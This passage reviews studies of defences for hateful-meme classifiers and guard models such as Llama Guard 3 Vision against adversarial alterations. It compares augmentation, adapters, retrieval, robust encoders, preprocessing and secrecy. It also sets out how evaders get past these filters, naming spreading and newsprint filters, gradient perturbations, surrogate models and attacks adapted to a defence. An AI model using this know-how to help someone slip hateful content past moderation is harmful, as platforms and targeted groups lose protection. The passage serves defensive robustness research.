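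The gain on Hateful Memes, by contrast, is three times the 0.82 points lost to the attacks, so the defence must have done more than repair damage. Adding the word "LOVE" had lowered UNITER's score by only 0.13 points, yet the defended classifier scored 6.39 points higher on those memes. The extra training therefore probably improved the classifier on ordinary memes too. The paper doesn't report the defended classifier's score on unaltered memes, but the added word changes so little that the score on memes with it can be used instead. The next table gives the macro-F1 scores that the paper's figures imply, without the defence and then with the average.

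| Alteration | Hateful Memes | HarMeme | MAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added word | 63.4 → 69.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 | 84.8 → 83.4 |
| Blurred caption | 65.0 → 69.7 | 68.5 → 72.0 | 83.7 → 82.6 |
| Strong salt-and-pepper | 61.5 → 63.4 | 61.9 → 65.6 | 80.6 → 78.2 |
| Newsprint | 60.2 → 60.0 | 70.7 → 68.6 | 78.2 → 73.3 |
| Strong spreading | 60.8 → 61.1 | 50.9 → 55.9 | 79.9 → 79.4 |
| Added word plus noise | 62.1 → 61.1 | 71.9 → 69.9 | 79.7 → 74.9 |

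On Hateful Memes, the undefended classifier scored 3.2 points lower with newsprint than with the added word. This gap widened to 9.8 points for the defended classifier because it had improved on easy memes but not on newsprint. On HarMeme, the defence did improve robustness. The corresponding gap for strong spreading shrank from 29.1 to 20.8 points, but the score of 55.9 is still only 7 points above a coin toss.

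None of the three defences helped against newsprint or the joint attack on any dataset. Aggarwal and colleagues leave both to future work.

One proposed explanation for the defences' failure on MAMI is that its images are poor, with a reported average "bit depth" of 4.30, compared with 9.54 for Hateful Memes and 43.90 for HarMeme. This explanation is weak. Bit depth is the number of bits that store a pixel's colour, which is separate from resolution. An ordinary colour photograph has 24, and 4.30 would allow only about 20 colours, so the figures may measure something else. Even if the figures are taken at face value, Hateful Memes is much closer to MAMI than to HarMeme, yet it gained the most from the defences.

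MAMI's images were also clear enough for UNITER to score 85 before any attack, its best result on the three datasets. Extra training therefore had less room to help, which could explain the pattern equally well. Shrinking HarMeme's images and repeating the training would test the explanation directly.

### A correction to the text features

Tong and colleagues added a small module to MemeBLIP2 that can adjust the caption's features before the classifier uses them. If x is the list of text features, the module computes:

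g = sigmoid(Wx + b)

y = x + s · g · MLP(LayerNorm(x))

The MLP is a small neural network that computes a correction. The gate g, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction is applied, and s is a learned scale. Suppose a feature is 0.50, the correction is −0.20 and s is 1. A gate of 0.9 changes the feature to 0.32, and a gate of 0.1 changes it to 0.48. Because the module only adds to x, the original features always remain part of the result. During training, dropout switches off random parts of the correction.

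Tong and colleagues call this a text-denoising adapter and say that the gate can learn to open for noisy captions and stay shut for clean ones. But they used no noisy data in training, and the formulas don't include a target that would teach the module what a clean caption's features look like. The adapter may have worked only as a few extra trainable layers.

Over the twelve pairs of caption and image noise, the module cut MemeBLIP2's average fall in F1 from 4.0 to 2.2 points. It also lowered F1 on unaltered memes from 75.5 to 73.1, and that accounts for the improvement:

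| | MemeBLIP2 | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on unaltered memes | 75.5 | 73.1 |
| Average F1 under attack | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| Worst F1 under attack | 67.4 | 69.1 |
| Average accuracy under attack | 72.0% | 70.9% |

The module raised F1 for only five of the twelve pairs. The worst case improved by 1.7 points, which might matter to a platform but is within the margin of error for about 1,000 memes. Tong and colleagues conclude that the module makes MemeBLIP2 the most robust of their detectors, but its accuracy under attack is marginally the lowest of the three specialised versions, since MemeCLIP averaged 71.3%.

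### Comparing a meme with stored examples

Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection*, tested whether their training method makes a large multimodal model more robust than ordinary fine-tuning does. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model, here Qwen2-VL-7B, to output "hateful" or "benign". Their method trains a small classifier on the model's internal features at the same time. It then freezes the large model and refines the added layers with a second contrastive loss:

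−log [ exp(sim(g, g⁺)) / (exp(sim(g, g⁺)) + exp(sim(g, g⁻))) ]

Here g is the meme's features, g⁺ is the features of a similar meme with the same label, and g⁻ is the features of a similar meme with the opposite label. This loss uses the labels, so it separates hateful from benign memes that look alike. The finished system can label a meme with the small classifier or by a vote among the most similar memes in a database, weighted by similarity.

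For the attack, the researchers used the strong salt-and-pepper noise from Aggarwal and colleagues on Hateful Memes.

| System | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy with noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.6% | 72.3% | 6.3 |
| New method, small classifier | 82.1% | 75.5% | 6.6 |
| New method, database vote | 81.8% | 76.6% | 5.2 |
| Database vote, with noisy examples added | 81.8% | 78.4% | 3.4 |

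Mei and colleagues' claim that their method degrades less than ordinary fine-tuning holds only for the database vote. The small classifier lost slightly more accuracy than fine-tuning did and stayed ahead because it started higher. Its higher score under noise is still an improvement for a platform.

The most useful result is in the last row, where adding noisy examples to the database recovered another 1.8 points without retraining. A platform could therefore respond as soon as it noticed a new kind of alteration. But the stored examples contained the same kind of noise as the test. The researchers didn't try storing one kind and testing on another, as happens when an evader switches filters.

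Ordinary fine-tuning lost three times as many points to this noise as UNITER did, but still scored about 11 points higher than UNITER with the noise added. The comparison is rough because Aggarwal and colleagues did not report the noise density, and it is unclear from the description of the new test whether OCR was rerun on the noisy memes.

### Encoders trained against attack

Replacing the image encoder is a more fundamental change. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied encoders that had learned from attacked images. Adversarial training of this kind solves two problems at once:

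minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ) ]

The inner part searches for the perturbation δ that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer part adjusts the model's weights θ to make the loss small even under that perturbation.

The researchers put different encoders into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and attacked each version with full access at a budget of 8/255. FARE is a version of CLIP that its developers adversarially fine-tuned while keeping its features close to the original's, so that it can replace CLIP in existing systems. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on attacked images throughout its original training on web-scale image-text data. The table shows accuracy over four question-answering datasets, and separately on TextVQA, the one with questions about writing in pictures.

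| Encoder | All questions, no attack | All questions, attacked | TextVQA, no attack | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.6% | 0% | 42.9% | 0% |
| FARE | 48.5% | 14.2% | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.9% | 25.9% | 39.0% | 16.4% |

Malik and colleagues then trained the rest of LLaVA on attacked images as well. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, accuracy under attack rose to 30.2%, but accuracy without an attack fell to 49.4%. With ordinary CLIP, the same training cut accuracy on unattacked images to 36.5% and left accuracy under attack at zero, which suggests that the later layers can't learn to compensate for an encoder whose features are so easily disturbed.

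These recoveries are much larger than those in the meme studies, and they hold against an attacker with the full weights. An attacker with only part of the system would probably do less damage. But the study covers captioning and question answering, so it doesn't show how much macro-F1 a meme classifier would keep. On TextVQA, FARE lost more than a quarter of CLIP's accuracy at reading text in pictures, which would matter for a meme system that reads captions without separate OCR.

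### Altering the image before classification

A defence that takes less computation is to process every uploaded image before classification to try to destroy any adversarial perturbation. Shi and colleagues tested three common operations against their attack, which makes Llama Guard 3 Vision classify safe images as unsafe. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded 78.4% of the time without preprocessing. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut this to 71.2%, Gaussian blur to 67.0%, and average smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the mean of its neighbourhood, to 61.4%.

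Even the best of the three therefore left more than three quarters of the attack's success intact. The table of results doesn't show how often the guard model misjudged ordinary images after the same processing. That error rate could be considerable for memes. Blurring the caption alone had lowered UNITER's performance on HarMeme by 9.99 points, so a platform would need to run OCR on the original image and smooth only the copy that goes to the image encoder.

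Malik and colleagues added random noise to the image. In LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, this raised performance under attack from near zero to roughly the level of the robust models and reduced performance on unattacked images only slightly. Adversarial features were much less stable than ordinary ones, so the noise moved them back towards the features of the original image, raising their cosine similarity to those features from 0.53 to 0.71.

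Noise has the opposite effect when an evader adds it, but the two results are compatible. Noise can spoil a gradient-designed perturbation because the perturbation depends on precise pixel values. More noise would be unlikely to help against salt-and-pepper specks or newsprint dots, which don't need that precision.

### When the attacker knows about the defence

Most of these tests are weak because they don't change the attack after adding the defence. An attacker who learns about smoothing can include it when computing gradients, because averaging pixels is differentiable. The new perturbation would then survive smoothing. The 61.4% figure applies to an attacker who doesn't know that the platform smooths its images, and it would probably be higher for one who does.

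Random noise is harder to plan for because it differs each time. The standard answer is to optimise for the average over many noisy versions n of the image:

maximise over |δ| ≤ ε the average over n of L(θ; x + δ + n)

Malik and colleagues gave their attacker this method and a noise range that covered the range the defence used, and the defence still helped considerably. They say it doesn't protect against an attacker with full access who adapts completely, and they recommend noise only as a practical defence against someone who lacks details of the processing. Their results for robust encoders are better supported, because they designed new perturbations using gradients through each defended model.

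The other studies did not adapt their attacks to the defences. Shi and colleagues processed finished images, and Mei and colleagues used one fixed kind of noise. Tong and colleagues don't report recomputing their model-based caption changes for the version with the new module.

Aggarwal and colleagues also used fixed filters, but their results allow a simple adaptive test, in which the attacker picks whichever of the nine alterations lowers the defended classifier's score most. On Hateful Memes, the lowest score is 60.0 with the defence and 60.2 without it. The defence lowers it from 78.2 to 73.3 on MAMI and raises it only on HarMeme, from 50.9 to 55.9. Choosing the most damaging filter this way requires feedback from the classifier or a good copy of it.

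Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, used gradients to replace words in comments until RoBERTa, a text model trained to detect toxicity, mislabelled them. Switching off one of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, then raised accuracy on the altered comments by 70.4 points from almost zero. This result can be misleading because it was measured on comments designed against the original model, rather than in a new attack on the modified one.

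The figure is even less reassuring because only 583 of the 7,400 test comments were toxic. The attack succeeded on 2,415 comments, so at least 76% of its successes were harmless comments that it made the model label toxic. A model that called everything harmless would get all of those right. Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that these heads mainly detect toxicity, and removing this one lowered accuracy by 11.6 points on a balanced test set with no attack. Much of the recovery may therefore have no value against someone trying to hide a toxic comment.

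### Withholding knowledge

A platform can also try to keep an attacker from learning enough about the classifier to design an effective perturbation. None of the studies here tested this defence on memes, so the evidence comes from comparing attackers with different knowledge.

If the training data is private, the attacker has to build a surrogate from other memes. In experiments by Evtimov and colleagues, image changes flipped 44% of correct answers for an attacker with the dataset and 12% to 17% for a skilled attacker with no part of the system. That difference is the most protection that keeping the data private could be expected to give in that setting. The real protection is probably smaller, because the second attacker used ordinary image classifiers, and a real attacker could train a surrogate on Hateful Memes or another public collection. No published experiment in this group tests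 that attacker against a meme classifier with private data. Keeping the data private also doesn't protect a public encoder.

Changing the encoder means the attacker no longer has an exact copy of the image features. Transfer results for image classifiers suggest that this helps a lot if the new features differ greatly from the public ones, but very little if fine-tuning barely changes them. Attacks also transferred poorly between guard models from different families, though they weren't designed to transfer. The experiment closest to practice is again missing. It would test an attack designed on public CLIP against a meme classifier that uses a privately fine-tuned version.

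Fine-tuning an encoder to keep its weights secret may also make it less robust. Malik and colleagues found that their adversarially trained encoder worked best when they left it frozen. Updating its weights during later adversarial training reduced the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. A platform that adopts such an encoder may have to either keep the public weights, which anyone can study, or alter them and lose some of the protection they provide. Training an encoder in-house on attacked images would avoid this choice, but it is expensive at that scale.

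Query limits make it harder to train a surrogate on the classifier's outputs or to find a perturbation by trial and error. But an attacker who already has a surrogate can design a perturbation on it without any queries. The meme studies don't report how success varies with the number of attempts, so a platform can't use them to choose a limit.

Secrecy has the least effect on the evaders researchers have found in practice. A strong pixel-spreading filter brought all three classifiers on HarMeme near or below chance, and applying it required no training data, encoder or queries.
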